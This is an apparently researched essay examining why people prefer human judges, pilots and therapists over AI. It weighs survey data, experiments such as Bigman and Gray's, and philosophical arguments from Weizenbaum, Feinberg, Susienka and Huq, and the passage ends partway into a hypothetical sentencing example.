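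People have the best practical reason to want a human therapist in a crisis. According to Dartmouth, Michael Heinz, the Therabot study's first author, said that no generative AI is ready to work "fully autonomously" in mental health because it might encounter so many high-risk situations. In Ueda and colleagues' survey, heavy users rated AI about as highly as professionals for general concerns but still favoured professionals for suicidal thoughts. Across the whole sample, however, people preferred professionals almost as strongly for general concerns as for suicidal thoughts, so fear of a crisis can't explain most of the preference.

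The people most at risk are more likely to rely on AI. Respondents who had thought about suicide in the past year had about 2.4 times the odds of being heavy AI users, after accounting for differences such as age, income and symptoms.

The surveys provide less evidence on whether people want someone they can hold responsible. The closest is that 62.5% of George Mason's respondents thought it extremely important for independent experts to review or certify AI mental health tools. This suggests that some of the demand for accountability is a demand for safe products, which a regulator could meet without putting a human in each conversation.

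### Why people act against their preference

For many people, the alternative to a chatbot is a long wait or no therapist at all. Michigan Public (2025) cites an estimate that the United States has one mental health clinician for every 340 people, and quotes Jacobson as saying that "one of the things that doesn't scale well is humans". George Mason's respondents listed low cost, quick access and round-the-clock availability among AI's main benefits, but 62% said they were unlikely to try an AI tool before seeking help from a professional.

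Most users do have human support, however. In Verasight's 2025 survey, *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else*, 53% said they could turn to a strong network of friends and family if they lost access to the chatbot, and 22% said they regularly saw a professional. Only 17% had nobody else to talk to. Friends can't always replace a therapist, and many of these people may still be unable to afford one. But some must find it easier to type to a chatbot at night than to wake a friend or wait for their next appointment.

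Others may want to keep their problems private. Awesome Capital's *More Youths Report Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health Advice* (2026), a blog post about a nationally representative survey, reports that 19% of Americans aged 12 to 21 used chatbots for mental health advice in 2025, up from 13% in an earlier survey. Of those users, 63% hadn't discussed it with anyone. Many might never have gone to a therapist, in which case therapists didn't lose them as clients. But if they get used to asking AI first, therapists could lose future clients who would still tell a pollster they prefer a human.

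## What do people value in a human decision-maker?

People resist machines in court, in the cockpit and in therapy, but they may want different things from the human in each. Passengers seem to want a pilot mainly for emergencies, while some people with a painful story to tell chose to wait for a human to read it, even though the reader would never reply. Experiments only partly support the best-known explanation, that people think machines lack a mind. They also suggest that people care how much discretion a decision involves, and that some want to keep decisions for themselves.

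### Thinking and feeling

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies of decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. In most of them, North American participants read about either a human or a machine making a decision, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that human or machine to make the decision.

| Decision | Machine | Human |
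|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 2.80 | 4.33 |
| Parole | 1.80 | 3.42 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who dies | 1.91 | 2.81 |
| Risky surgery on a child, who recovers | 2.71 | 3.43 |
| A drone strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 1.69 | 2.97 |

In the surgery story, a car has hit a child, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could cure him but has a 5% chance of killing him. Nobody can reach his parents, so either a doctor or a computer system called HealthComp has to choose. People preferred the doctor to decide even when they knew the operation had worked. In another study, ratings were higher when a drone strike succeeded, but the gap between the ratings for a colonel and a computer did not detectably narrow.

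Bigman and Gray conclude that expecting machines to decide worse is not the only reason people object to them. One good outcome can't establish this, because a reader may be glad that the child recovered and still think HealthComp got lucky.

Participants also rated each decision-maker's ability to think, which included planning and communicating, and to feel emotions such as fear and happiness. In the parole study, the computer scored 2.7 out of 5 for thinking and 1.2 for feeling, while a human committee scored 3.9 and 3.7.

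Bigman and Gray used mediation analysis to test whether these beliefs explained the aversion. The method estimates how big the gap would be if people credited the human and the machine with equal minds. For parole, the gap shrank from 1.6 points to about 0.6, so beliefs about minds accounted for roughly 60% of it. In both surgery studies, no detectable gap remained.

These estimates are less reliable than they appear. They extrapolate to a machine with feelings, but hardly any participants thought the machines had feelings. In the surgery and drone studies, people also rated the machine's mind after saying whether it should decide, so some may have rated its mind lower because they had just rejected it.

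A better test is to change what people believe about a decider's mind. Bigman and Gray played participants a recording of HealthComp, in either a flat voice that described it as emotionless or an expressive voice that described it as able to feel. The expressive version raised ratings of HealthComp's capacity to feel from 1.1 to about 2, but people were not detectably more willing to let it decide. Bigman and Gray suspect that a computer with feelings unnerved people, cancelling any benefit.

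The same approach worked better with a human. Participants found it more acceptable for a colonel to decide on a drone strike if the story gave him a strong capacity for thinking (3.3 against 2.7) or feeling (3.2 against 2.8). People therefore seem to value both capacities in a decision-maker, but an emotional voice may not convince them that a machine has either.

Most people still accepted the machine's help. When 100 participants chose who should decide about the surgery, 64 wanted the doctor to make the final decision with advice from HealthComp, 32 wanted the doctor to decide without it, and 4 wanted HealthComp to decide.

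### Do the findings apply to current AI?

Participants in these studies judged the machines of 2018. They saw a picture of a supercomputer or read about an "autonomous statistics-based computer system". A current chatbot can discuss the operation, give reasons and answer objections, so people may well credit it with more of a mind. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reviews research on this and reports that people generally see systems such as ChatGPT as having a moderate capacity to think and act, but almost no capacity to feel.

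If people now believe that machines can think but not feel, it matters which ability they care about. When the surgery succeeded, doubts about HealthComp's ability to think explained a detectable part of the gap, but doubts about its ability to feel did not. This suggests that people could come to accept AI for some medical decisions without believing that it feels. But this was one study, and both doubts seemed to matter in the others.

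People's view of a machine's mind can also depend on what it does. *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas* reports that participants generally saw less capacity for moral choice in an AI than in a human driver. There was no detectable difference when both chose to save the person in the car.

Newer experiments have tested large language models directly, though only in games about splitting money. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), 2,658 people judged how a model should behave when it acts for someone. They objected to the model giving another player less than half when that player couldn't refuse, and to offers that shortchanged the person it represented, even if the other player gained. But they accepted a model turning down an offer outright. People evidently don't reject every decision a machine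 makes, although the stakes in refusing a few dollars are much lower than in refusing parole.

### Distrusting how a machine decides

People can agree with a machine's decision and still distrust how it decides. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, studied this in four experiments with 2,604 people. In the first, about 1,000 people in Britain read dilemmas about whether to sacrifice one person to save several, along with a human or AI adviser's recommendation for or against the sacrifice.

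Across the experiments, people trusted AI advisers less than human ones. They trusted both kinds less when the advice was utilitarian, meaning that it was based only on an act's consequences and so could favour killing one person to save five. People also expected AI to be utilitarian. Even those who agreed with an AI's decision expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a human.

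This may be why a successful operation didn't win people over to HealthComp. People may judge the rule they think produced a decision, as well as its outcome, and worry about what the same rule would lead to next time. A machine that saves this child by following the odds might sacrifice another child for the same reason. In that case, a good record would reassure people only if they also understood how the machine reached its decisions.

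However, people may follow advice from an AI they distrust. Myers and Everett describe a 2023 experiment in which Krügel and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's advice on a dilemma and attributed it to either ChatGPT or a human. The advice influenced people's judgments equally whichever label it carried. The Japanese jurors who heard from a judge and an AI likewise showed no sign of giving more weight to the judge's recommendation.

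### Applying rules and making them

People are more open to a machine when someone else has already set the moral standards. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) asked 302 Americans about a clothing company that wanted to keep forced labour out of its supply chain. About half read that the company had adopted outside standards and needed someone to apply them, while the rest read that it needed someone to work out its own standards. Participants then used a slider to rate who would produce more ethical results, from 0 for a human to 100 for an AI.

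The average answer was 34.5 for making the rules, which favoured the human, and 46.9 for applying them. Chance could explain the gap between 46.9 and 50, so people were about evenly divided on who should apply the rules. Individual answers varied so widely that many people must have placed the slider near one end or the other.

Participants' explanations fit this pattern. Of those who read about applying rules, 35% said that AI has no selfish motives, compared with 18% of those who read about making rules. Participants who read about making rules were more likely to say that morality needs a human (52%) than those who read about applying them (33%).

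In four other experiments, Nyilasy and colleagues found that people preferred companies that had an AI check their ethics. For athletic shoes, willingness to buy averaged 4.9 out of 7 with an AI in this role and 4.5 with a human executive. But the stories drew attention to the money executives could make by ignoring the rules, which gave readers an obvious reason to suspect the human. The AI had no such lead over Everett, who wasn't an executive, though that study asked a different question.

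The AI may lead because people are more suspicious of humans, but a direct test of this was inconclusive. Nyilasy and colleagues told some participants that the AI or the executive had previously put profit before ethics. If suspicion explained the lead, this should have removed it, but the AI stayed about 0.3 points ahead. However, participants still suspected the human more than the AI, so suspicion could still explain the lead.

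Discretion also mattered in the game where rule-breakers chose who would punish them. The human judges were reluctant to hand over their decisions unless a fixed table left them nothing to decide. Many people might accept a machine that fines every speeding driver the same amount, but want a person to decide whether a father rushing his child to hospital deserves mercy.

The line between making and applying a rule isn't always clear. Someone checking a supplier may have to decide whether a worker in debt to her employer is free to leave, which takes moral judgment even if the company has banned forced labour. People's tolerance for AI that applies rules could still help a head office centralize decisions, because the office could write detailed rules and have a machine apply them everywhere, leaving little visible discretion for people to object to.

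### Status and responsibility

People may also give humans credit simply for being human. In *Social Status and the Moral Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence*, Schenk, Müller and Keiser (2024) had 578 German speakers read stories about diagnosing cancer, hiring staff and checking facts for a newspaper. The stories varied in whether a person or a machine did the job, how well it went, whether the decider was biased against people from migrant families, and whether the organisation ranked near the top or bottom of its field. Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how morally acceptable it was to use that person or machine.

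Having a human decide instead of an AI raised acceptance by 1.2 points. A good outcome instead of a bad one raised it by 1.1 points, and a lack of bias raised it by about the same amount. Giving reasons for the decision raised it by 0.5 points, and a high ranking by 0.3.

Schenk and colleagues think the human advantage comes from status, with people giving a human the benefit of the doubt much as they do a famous hospital. But they didn't measure what respondents expected of each decider. The stories may also have favoured the human, because they pointed out that the AI worked without human supervision, while few people find it morally questionable for a hospital to employ a doctor.

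Respondents accepted a self-learning AI no more than a simple computer program, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people judge machines by how well they think. Respondents may have treated all machines alike because the stories didn't define AI, or they may have cared only whether the decision-maker was human.

The human advantage was smaller when the decision-maker was biased. Bias lowered acceptance of a human by 1.7 points and of an AI by 0.8. This may be because people hold a biased doctor responsible in a way they don't hold a program responsible, but Schenk and colleagues didn't ask about responsibility, so this is a guess.

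*It’s the AI’s fault, not mine* examines blame more directly, in an experiment with about 100 people. Participants who were led to see an AI as having more of a mind held it more responsible and its company less. Both effects were modest and only just passed a lenient statistical test. If they are real, a company that makes its AI seem more human to win people's trust may also escape some of the blame when the AI goes wrong.

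### Wanting to decide for oneself

People can value making a decision even when they don't expect to make it better than anyone else. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, found that most experimental subjects valued the right to decide beyond any practical benefit it brought them. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, give the example of someone who plans her own holiday even though an algorithm would plan it better. She may enjoy the planning, want to learn from her mistakes, or like knowing the choice was hers.

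Wanting control over one's own life is different from wanting a human to decide. A defendant doesn't sentence himself and a passenger doesn't fly the plane, so neither has more control with a human in charge than with a machine. A patient who wants to run her own life may resent a doctor's orders as much as a computer's. She might prefer a chatbot because she can ignore it. Sunstein and Gaffe add that some people find choosing stressful and would gladly leave it to an algorithm.

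Judges, pilots and clinicians are the people who would lose the right to decide. Sunstein and Gaffe suggest that experts may also resist algorithms because a better algorithm would mean their skills aren't special. This could be another reason clinicians were more sceptical of AI therapy than the public was.

Professionals who want to keep making their own decisions have a reason to oppose centralization whether or not it involves AI. The intake clinician in the clinic chain would lose the same authority whether a program or a dozen experienced humans at head office took over her decision.

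### Mistake, reasonable doubt or value

Whether it makes sense to prefer a human depends partly on who decides better. Sunstein and Gaffe say this preference appears to be a mistake if the algorithm is more accurate, is not a mistake if the human is, and may or may not be one if nobody knows which is better. Much of the aversion to algorithms in surveys and experiments belongs to the last case, because people had little or no information about how often the human or the algorithm was right.

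Even good information about how algorithms and people compare on average may not show which would do better in a particular case. Sunstein and Gaffe cite research on bail in which an algorithm outperformed 90% of judges but the best 10% outperformed the algorithm, so a defendant would need to know which group his judge was in.

Greater accuracy also can't satisfy someone who wants comfort from a person who cares. Sunstein and Gaffe recognise such motives among the causes of aversion, including a moral sense that a human ought to make certain decisions. They suspect that this sense may sometimes be an unexamined rule of thumb, and that strong evidence of better results could weaken it. If it did, the objection probably rested on a mistake or a doubt. People who understood and believed the evidence but still wanted a human probably valued something besides better results.

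Bigman and Gray came close to running this test. They told some participants that the doctor and HealthComp both had a 75% success rate, and only 7% chose HealthComp. That rose to 72% when HealthComp's success rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%. A large enough difference in performance therefore outweighed most people's preference for the doctor. The other 28% may have valued a human decision for its own sake or doubted the figures.

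Performance mattered much less when people didn't have to choose between the doctor and HealthComp. Other participants read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average, then rated either the doctor or HealthComp alone. A success rate of 95% instead of 75% made no detectable difference to the ratings of either. Bigman and Gray conclude that a machine's greater expertise reduces the aversion only when that expertise is made very obvious. A court or hospital that only published its AI's accuracy might therefore persuade few people, even if they knew the human average.

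### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different expectations for the three jobs.

| What people care about | Judges | Pilots | Therapists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to think | Resistance falls as AI reasons better about cases | Resistance falls as AI handles emergencies better | Resistance to AI's advice falls, but not necessarily to its sympathy |
| Ability to feel | People still want a human where mercy matters | Little effect | People still want a human for comfort |
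| How the machine decides | People fear that AI will punish one person to deter others | People fear that AI will trade some lives for others in a crash | Clients fear that AI will weigh their interests against other people's |
| Discretion | People accept AI for fixed penalties sooner than for open-ended sentencing | People accept AI for routine flying sooner than for emergencies | People accept AI for set exercises sooner than for open-ended conversation |
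| Human status | A human keeps some advantage at equal accuracy | A human keeps some advantage at equal safety | A human keeps some advantage with equal results |
| Keeping one's own decisions | Judges resist, but defendants have no decision to lose | Pilots resist, but passengers have no decision to lose | Therapists resist, but clients may like a chatbot they control |

The evidence on pilots best fits the view that passengers care about a pilot's ability to think. Passengers worried about emergencies and reliability, and most would consider flying on a pilotless plane if it had a better safety record than human-flown ones. If they cared much about the pilot being human, we would expect more of them to refuse.

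In therapy, a human's feelings seem to matter more. When people believed that a human had written a reply, they valued its sympathy more but thought it showed about as much understanding. A human's discretion to adapt the treatment may matter too. The small trial of the Swedish course for social anxiety found no sign that human feedback worked better than AI feedback, perhaps because the course followed a set programme that left little room for this discretion.

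It is harder to predict whether people will want a human judge, because judging involves both kinds of ability and a lot of discretion. People rated a small penalty for dog waste as equally fair from a judge or an AI, which fits the idea that they mind machines less in routine cases. But in another experiment, participants trusted a robot judge that showed empathy as much as they trusted a human judge. HealthComp's expressive voice had no similar effect, so it is unclear whether a machine has to feel mercy for people to accept its sentence, or only has to show it convincingly.

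## Are there good reasons for the preference?

Some people would still want a human judge or therapist even if they accepted that a machine did the job just as well. The arguments for this preference are fairly strong in serious criminal sentencing and weaker in therapy, and they hardly apply to flying.

### Weizenbaum against McCarthy

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, created ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist's side of a conversation. He was disturbed by how much people read into it. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he accepted that computers could produce rulings and diagnoses, but argued that they ought not to do the work of judges or psychiatrists, however capable they became. In a passage quoted in *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024), he grants that computers may sometimes reach "correct" decisions, but "always and necessarily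 on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, reduced the book to a short argument that we shouldn't give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy. Its premises are that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons, and that computers can never fully understand human problems because language can't capture some parts of human experience.

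Buchanan, also a computer scientist, doubted the starting point. He pointed out that we sometimes want others to treat us as anonymous, as when we vote. A defendant might likewise want a judge to ignore much about him, such as his accent or his father's job. The moral rule therefore needs an account of when people are entitled to be treated as whole people.

John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, attacked the claim about understanding. According to Weizenbaum's book, McCarthy had once asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered "nothing". McCarthy reviewed the book harshly, and the two men traded replies in April 1976. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied setting any limit on how intelligent computers could become. He argued that a computer's intelligence will stay alien to some human affairs because it doesn't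 grow up among people.

In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) offered as a counterexample people who can neither see nor hear. Their experiences are very different from everyone else's, yet they come to view the world in a surprisingly similar way. The comparison is weaker than he thought, since these people still have human bodies and families. In *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (1986) wrote that he saw no limit to how well a program might eventually understand humans. Modern language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing, have since made that look more plausible.

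On therapy, McCarthy couldn't see what was wrong with a machine that cured people. Weizenbaum answered that lobotomy "cures" some disorders too, at a terrible price to the patient. He thought many surgeons come to see everyone as an object to cut and sew, and he feared that patients of a machine would come to see themselves that way. McCarthy replied that an operation that destroys someone's personality isn't a cure. He asked whether it would be immoral to try to build a computer psychiatrist if its makers tested it for efficacy and side effects, as medicine normally requires. (He thought it was too early to try.)

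McCarthy had the stronger argument in this exchange, because Weizenbaum's fear about patients is a prediction that a trial could check. Therabot's users felt a bond with the chatbot, which one wouldn't expect from people who had started to feel like objects. But the trial's reported results don't cover how users saw themselves. Weizenbaum also worried that machine therapy would change a culture's idea of what a human being is, and no trial of a single chatbot could detect that.

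His position on judges needs more support than he gave it. He wrote that we ought not to give computers tasks that demand wisdom because we do not "now" know how to make them wise. If that is the reason, it stops applying once somebody finds out how. Later writers have looked for reasons that would still apply then.

### Blame

One such reason begins with what punishment is for. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965) that punishment expresses a community's disapproval, as well as making the offender suffer. He contrasted it with mere penalties, such as parking tickets. A ticket and a criminal fine might cost a driver the same amount, but only the criminal fine brands her as a wrongdoer. Feinberg was not writing about machines. Extending his account to them takes two more steps:

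1. Punishment condemns the offender.
2. Only a member of the moral community, who answers to the same standards as the offender, can condemn anyone.
3. A machine is not a member of the moral community.
4. So a machine cannot properly punish.

The argument is weakest in its claim about who can condemn. Feinberg himself allowed that the condemnation may come from the people in whose name an authority punishes. A judge speaks for the public, and it isn't obvious why the public couldn't speak through a program, as it already does through a printed statute.

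A defender of human judges can reply that a statute condemns burglary in general, but somebody still has to work out how much blame a particular burglar deserves. If no person has done so, the community has no view of him for the program to convey. Legislators could try to solve this by endorsing the program's results in advance, much as they fix minimum terms for some crimes. That seems fine for speeding, where there is little to weigh, but it is much less convincing for manslaughter, because legislators can't have formed a view about circumstances they never considered.

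Feinberg also separated condemnation from what he called hard treatment, such as prison, and imagined a society that condemned offenders through a solemn public ritual instead. A court might divide the work this way, with a judge condemning the offender and a machine setting the number of years. But courts usually show how seriously they take a crime through the length of the sentence. A judge who thinks an offence was dreadful, but has to read out a six-month term she can't change, no longer controls how much condemnation the sentence expresses.

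The argument from blame therefore supports keeping human judges where a sentence involves moral discretion, but barely supports keeping them for fixed fines.

### Role reversal

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, wanted a defence of human judgment that doesn't rely on machines making mistakes. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think it plausible today that humans catch errors that machines miss, but expect this defence to "wear thin as technology evolves". They start from equality between citizens:

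1. In a democracy, citizens govern one another as equals.
2. Equals may judge one another only if those who judge are liable to face the same judgment.
3. A machine cannot stand trial or serve a sentence.
4. So a machine should not judge.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour this year knows that he or she could be on trial next year. In their view, this gives the decision a "there but for the grace of god" quality and makes it a form of self-rule. They would accept robot judges once the legal system also has robot defendants.

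Real judges fit this ideal only loosely. A well-paid judge is unlikely to be charged with stealing food, and a sixty-year-old judge in a juvenile court will never appear there as a defendant. One could reply that a judge only needs to be bound by the law, however unlikely she is to break it. That answers the theft example, but for the juvenile court one would have to add that the judge was once young enough to be tried there.

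A more serious objection is that role reversal may matter only as a means to other ends. We want judges to live under the law because people who are exempt from it tend to abuse it or forget what it is like to be subject to it. A program has no salary to protect or friends to favour. If the citizens who approve its rules can go to prison under them, they already have a reason to keep the rules humane.

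Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that a humane legal system depends on mercy, that role reversal makes mercy possible, and that nobody can automate it even in principle. A merciful judge spares someone who has no claim to leniency. A programmer could easily shorten the sentence of every defendant with a sick child, but that would be a rule, and the defendants who met its terms would be entitled to the reduction. The players in Locci and Massoni's punishment game seem to have felt this difference, because they gave a human more credit than a random draw for the same mild penalty.

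However, a judge who thinks "that could have been me" will think it more readily about a defendant who talks like her and went to a similar school. The same discretion allows both mercy and favouritism, so role reversal is a better argument for some judges than for others.

### Dignity

The person who receives a decision may also be entitled to something from whoever makes it. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, builds on recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect that all people deserve simply because they are moral agents. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

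1. We owe every person recognition respect.
2. When judges or doctors make life-changing decisions about people in their care, respect requires someone to bear the moral weight. That person has to grasp what the decision will do to this particular life, and endorse it as their own judgment.
3. An AI cannot bear this weight, because it lacks self-consciousness, a body like ours and a share in human vulnerability.
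4. So an AI's decision can fail to respect someone even if it is correct, and in some high-stakes cases people have a right to a human decision.

Suppose an insurer refuses to pay for a treatment that might save a woman's life. If a program made the decision and a clerk reads it out, nobody has faced what it means for her. Susienka thinks the woman deserves to have someone do that, even if the clerk is kind and the decision is right.

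Susienka considers the objection that an unbiased program would treat everyone as equals because it would put everyone through the same process. She answers that people can all receive the same treatment without anyone recognising them. She also anticipates the objection that she assumes AI can't be a moral agent. Even if it could be one, she writes, we would still have to ask whether to hand our duties to an agent outside the relationships that created them. For example, a doctor has obligations to her own patient that even a wise stranger does not.

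She goes too far when she objects that AI judges people by statistics about others and says that probability tells us nothing about an individual case. A patient learns something useful about his own prospects when a surgeon tells him that nine in ten people survive the operation. An experienced judge who suspects that a young man will reoffend is also relying on her experience with other defendants.

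A harder objection to answer is that human officials often don't feel the weight of their decisions either. A judge with dozens of cases to finish before lunch may barely look at the defendant. If dignity requires real attention, she fails him too, and a court might serve him better by giving the paperwork to a machine so that she has time to listen. Susienka could agree with all of this and still hold that people are entitled to a kind of attention that a human can give, even if a particular official might not give it.

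For the same reason, Susienka doubts that letting a human override the machine is enough. She cites Karen Yeung's warning that the humans in such systems may become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame despite having only partial control. Dignity therefore requires human control in the strict sense, which means more than signing off on the machine's output.

The argument partly applies to therapy. A client may want someone to understand what she has been through and respond to her in particular. But a therapist does not usually have power over her the way a judge has power over a defendant, so she is hardly wronged if she chooses to use a chatbot. It would be a problem if a clinic offered her only a chatbot.

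### The value of choice

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), distinguished three reasons to want an outcome to depend on one's own choice. Instrumental reasons are about getting what one wants. People usually enjoy dinner more if they order it themselves, though not if they can't read the menu. Representative reasons are about what a choice expresses. A husband wants to pick his wife's anniversary present himself, even if a shop assistant has better taste. Symbolic reasons are about standing. If other adults choose whom to marry but one woman's parents choose for her, this suggests that she isn't competent to run her own life.

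Better machines weaken only the instrumental reason. A program that chose perfect presents would still not express the husband's feelings.

But Scanlon's reasons don't directly favour a human judge, because a defendant doesn't choose his sentence whether a person or a machine sets it. They apply more naturally to choosing who decides. A client has an instrumental reason to pick her own therapist, since she probably knows whom she can talk to. She has a symbolic reason to object if a clinic offers human therapists to wealthy clients and only software to poor ones. These are reasons to make a human available, but they are equally good reasons to let someone who is ashamed of a problem take it to a chatbot.

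Such a right has limits, because one person's choice may burden others. If a clinic has few therapists, every client who insists on one makes the others wait longer. Scanlon gives reasons why a choice is valuable to the person who has it, but those reasons alone aren't enough to decide how much others should give up for it.

Citizens may also want a say as a group, because they have a representative reason to want the punishments that courts impose in their name to reflect what they think. Susienka, borrowing the philosopher John Dewey's idea of "effective responsibility", worries that people who hand hard decisions to machines will stop feeling responsible for their society. A judge who has to impose a cruel sentence face to face may start to question the law behind it.

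But citizens already leave sentencing to officials they have never met. An elected legislature could probably control one program more closely than it controls thousands of judges. If punishment should express the public's own judgment, that closer control might be a reason to centralize sentencing, though a poor one if few citizens understood the program or had real influence on it.

### What is left in the cockpit

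These arguments are much weaker for flying. A pilot landing in a crosswind isn't passing judgment on the passengers, so the argument from blame doesn't apply.

A pilot on board would die in the same crash as the passengers, but this only superficially resembles role reversal in judging. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want judges to be liable to face judgment themselves because this makes them the equals of the people they judge. The pilot's shared danger matters to passengers because it gives him a reason to be careful, so they lose nothing if a machine flies more safely without such a reason.

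Dignity might matter in a rare emergency. A pilot who can't reach a runway may have to choose between landing on a river, which endangers the passengers, and on a road, which endangers people on the ground. The Kingston survey respondent, himself a pilot, who called the pilot "the conscience of the flight" may have been thinking of such a choice. But a pilot would have only seconds to decide and would know nothing about the individuals involved, so he could hardly give any of them the recognition that Susienka describes. She sets self-driving cars and autonomous weapons apart from her main cases partly because they often require such urgent decisions. Engineers and regulators could consider these emergencies in advance and take responsibility for the rules they chose.

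The remaining argument for the preference is that people should be able to choose. A passenger who likes having a human pilot can reasonably pay extra for one, as she might for legroom. But she can't buy a pilot for her seat alone. Her preference raises the fare for everyone on the plane, and it also raises their risk if a pilotless plane would be safer. So passengers have good reason to insist on a pilot only while pilots make flying safer.

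### Huq's critique and the judges we have

Many governments, including the European Union, China and Canada, have endorsed a "right to human decision" in some form, according to *The right to human decision*. The legal scholar Aziz Huq doubts that such a right has a good general justification. His *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) examines four possible grounds for it in decisions by the state: humans might be more accurate across the population; people might have an interest in taking part and hearing reasons; machine decisions might be too poorly reasoned or not tailored enough to the individual; and machines might harm society more widely, for example by concentrating power.

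Huq concludes that none of these supports a general right to a human decision. If a program is inaccurate, one can demand a better program. If it gives no reasons, one can demand reasons, and human officials don't always give honest ones. A human in the post also does little to correct an imbalance of power between the state and the people it monitors. As The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises the proposal, we should insist on better decisions, whether they come from humans or machines. (Susienka lists Huq among the advocates of a right to a human decision, which gets his position backwards.)

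In *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, a 1970s article, the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato made an older version of this challenge. He used the idea of a computer judge to test whether we really have the rule of law rather than the rule of persons. If the law settles a case, it is unclear why it should matter who applies it, but if it doesn't, the judge's own inclinations may decide the outcome. D'Amato thought judges were exceptionally good at rationalising their results.

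Judges' inclinations vary more than people may realize. *Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes a 1981 study in which 208 American federal judges read the same 16 hypothetical cases. They agreed unanimously on whether to impose prison in only three. In one fraud case, the average term was eight and a half years and the longest was life. A defendant assigned to a harsh judge could lose decades for reasons unrelated to what he did, which is hard to reconcile with respect for his dignity.

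Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, call this kind of reasoning the "Awful Human Argument." They accept that human decisions are often bad, but argue that it doesn't follow that a machine's are better. They say a machine gives more weight to what can be measured, so it makes a different decision rather than the same one with the bias removed. They think human lives are too complicated to judge this way, and that machines can't yet handle the emotional and moral side of judging people.

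The record of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending, supports their caution. Susienka recounts that it wrongly marked Black people as high risk more often than white people, and wrongly marked white people as low risk more often than Black people. The company that owns COMPAS rejects much of the criticism, and the dispute is partly about how to define fairness. But COMPAS reduces a person to a score, while a current language model can read a letter from a defendant's mother and discuss what it shows about him. The complaint that machines only process numbers therefore applies much more to older tools than to new ones.

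Langford (2020) seems right to argue that critics of automated decisions should weigh machine failures against human ones. With that comparison in view, Huq's critique greatly weakens the claim that people need a human for the sake of accuracy or good reasons. It weakens the argument from blame less, since making a program more accurate does not make it a member of the moral community. But anyone who relies on the argument from blame has to explain why proper condemnation is worth the extra years in prison that an erratic judge may impose.

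### Is it enough that many people want it?

If all these arguments failed and most people still wanted human judges, their preference alone would not make it wrong to use machine judges. Susienka quotes the philosopher John Harris, who argued in a discussion of whom a self-driving car should save that a preference, such as Hitler's, does not become moral because millions share it.

Popular feeling can still matter in practice, because courts have few means of forcing everyone to obey and depend on losing parties to accept most rulings voluntarily. If people refused to accept sentences from a machine, a government would have a good reason not to introduce machine sentencing, even if it thought the refusal silly. Political philosophers distinguish the legitimacy people believe an institution has from the legitimacy it deserves. Acceptance is direct evidence only of the belief. It can contribute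 to deserved legitimacy if people have a right to decide together how the state will judge them, and have freely chosen to be judged by humans.

This reason holds only while people have the feeling, and using the machines may change it. Re and Solow-Niederman expect AI courts to shift the values of lawyers and the public away from "equitable justice", which leaves room for moral discretion, towards "codified justice", which is more standardised. People who grew up with such courts might find it odd that a sentence once depended on a judge's sympathy. Their acceptance would be genuine but weak evidence that the change had been a good idea, because the courts would have helped to produce it.

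Customers have also wanted things that no company should have given them. Even if most passengers in 1960 would have felt safer with a white man at the controls, airlines should not have turned away women and Black pilots. Pan Am hired only women as flight attendants and defended the policy partly by showing that passengers preferred them. In 1971 a US federal appeals court rejected that defence, reasoning that the law against discrimination was meant partly to overcome such preferences.

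The airline that turned away a Black pilot wronged him by denying him a job and treating him as an inferior. Passengers who insist on a human pilot don't wrong a flight computer in the same way, because it loses nothing when they avoid it, at least if it has no interests of its own.

Preferring humans can still hurt people. If pilotless planes were safer, more people would die if airlines kept pilots to reassure nervous passengers. If machines were fairer judges, the people harmed by keeping human judges would mostly be defendants, many of them from groups that human judges have treated badly. So comparing the preference to prejudice is a fair warning, even though the preference doesn't wrong the machine.

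Some preferences about a provider's sex are legitimate and should be respected. Many clinics let a woman who has survived rape ask for a female therapist, and few people object. Her request bears on the therapy itself, because she may not be able to speak freely to a man, whereas a passenger's wish for a male pilot has nothing to do with flying. By the same test, a client's wish for a therapist who can care about her deserves weight, and so does a citizen's wish for a judge who can answer for a sentence. A wish for a human pilot deserves weight as long as having one makes flights safer; after that, it is a taste that passengers may indulge at their own expense.

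### One burglary, two sentences

Suppose Dana, who is 24, breaks into an empty house and steals jewellery. The law allows any term up to five years. Nobody can look up the correct sentence, so a sentence counts as accurate here if it is close to what a large panel of experienced judges would agree on after long discussion. For Dana, that is 18 months. A human judge and a program would each give her 21 months, and each is off by three months on average across all cases.

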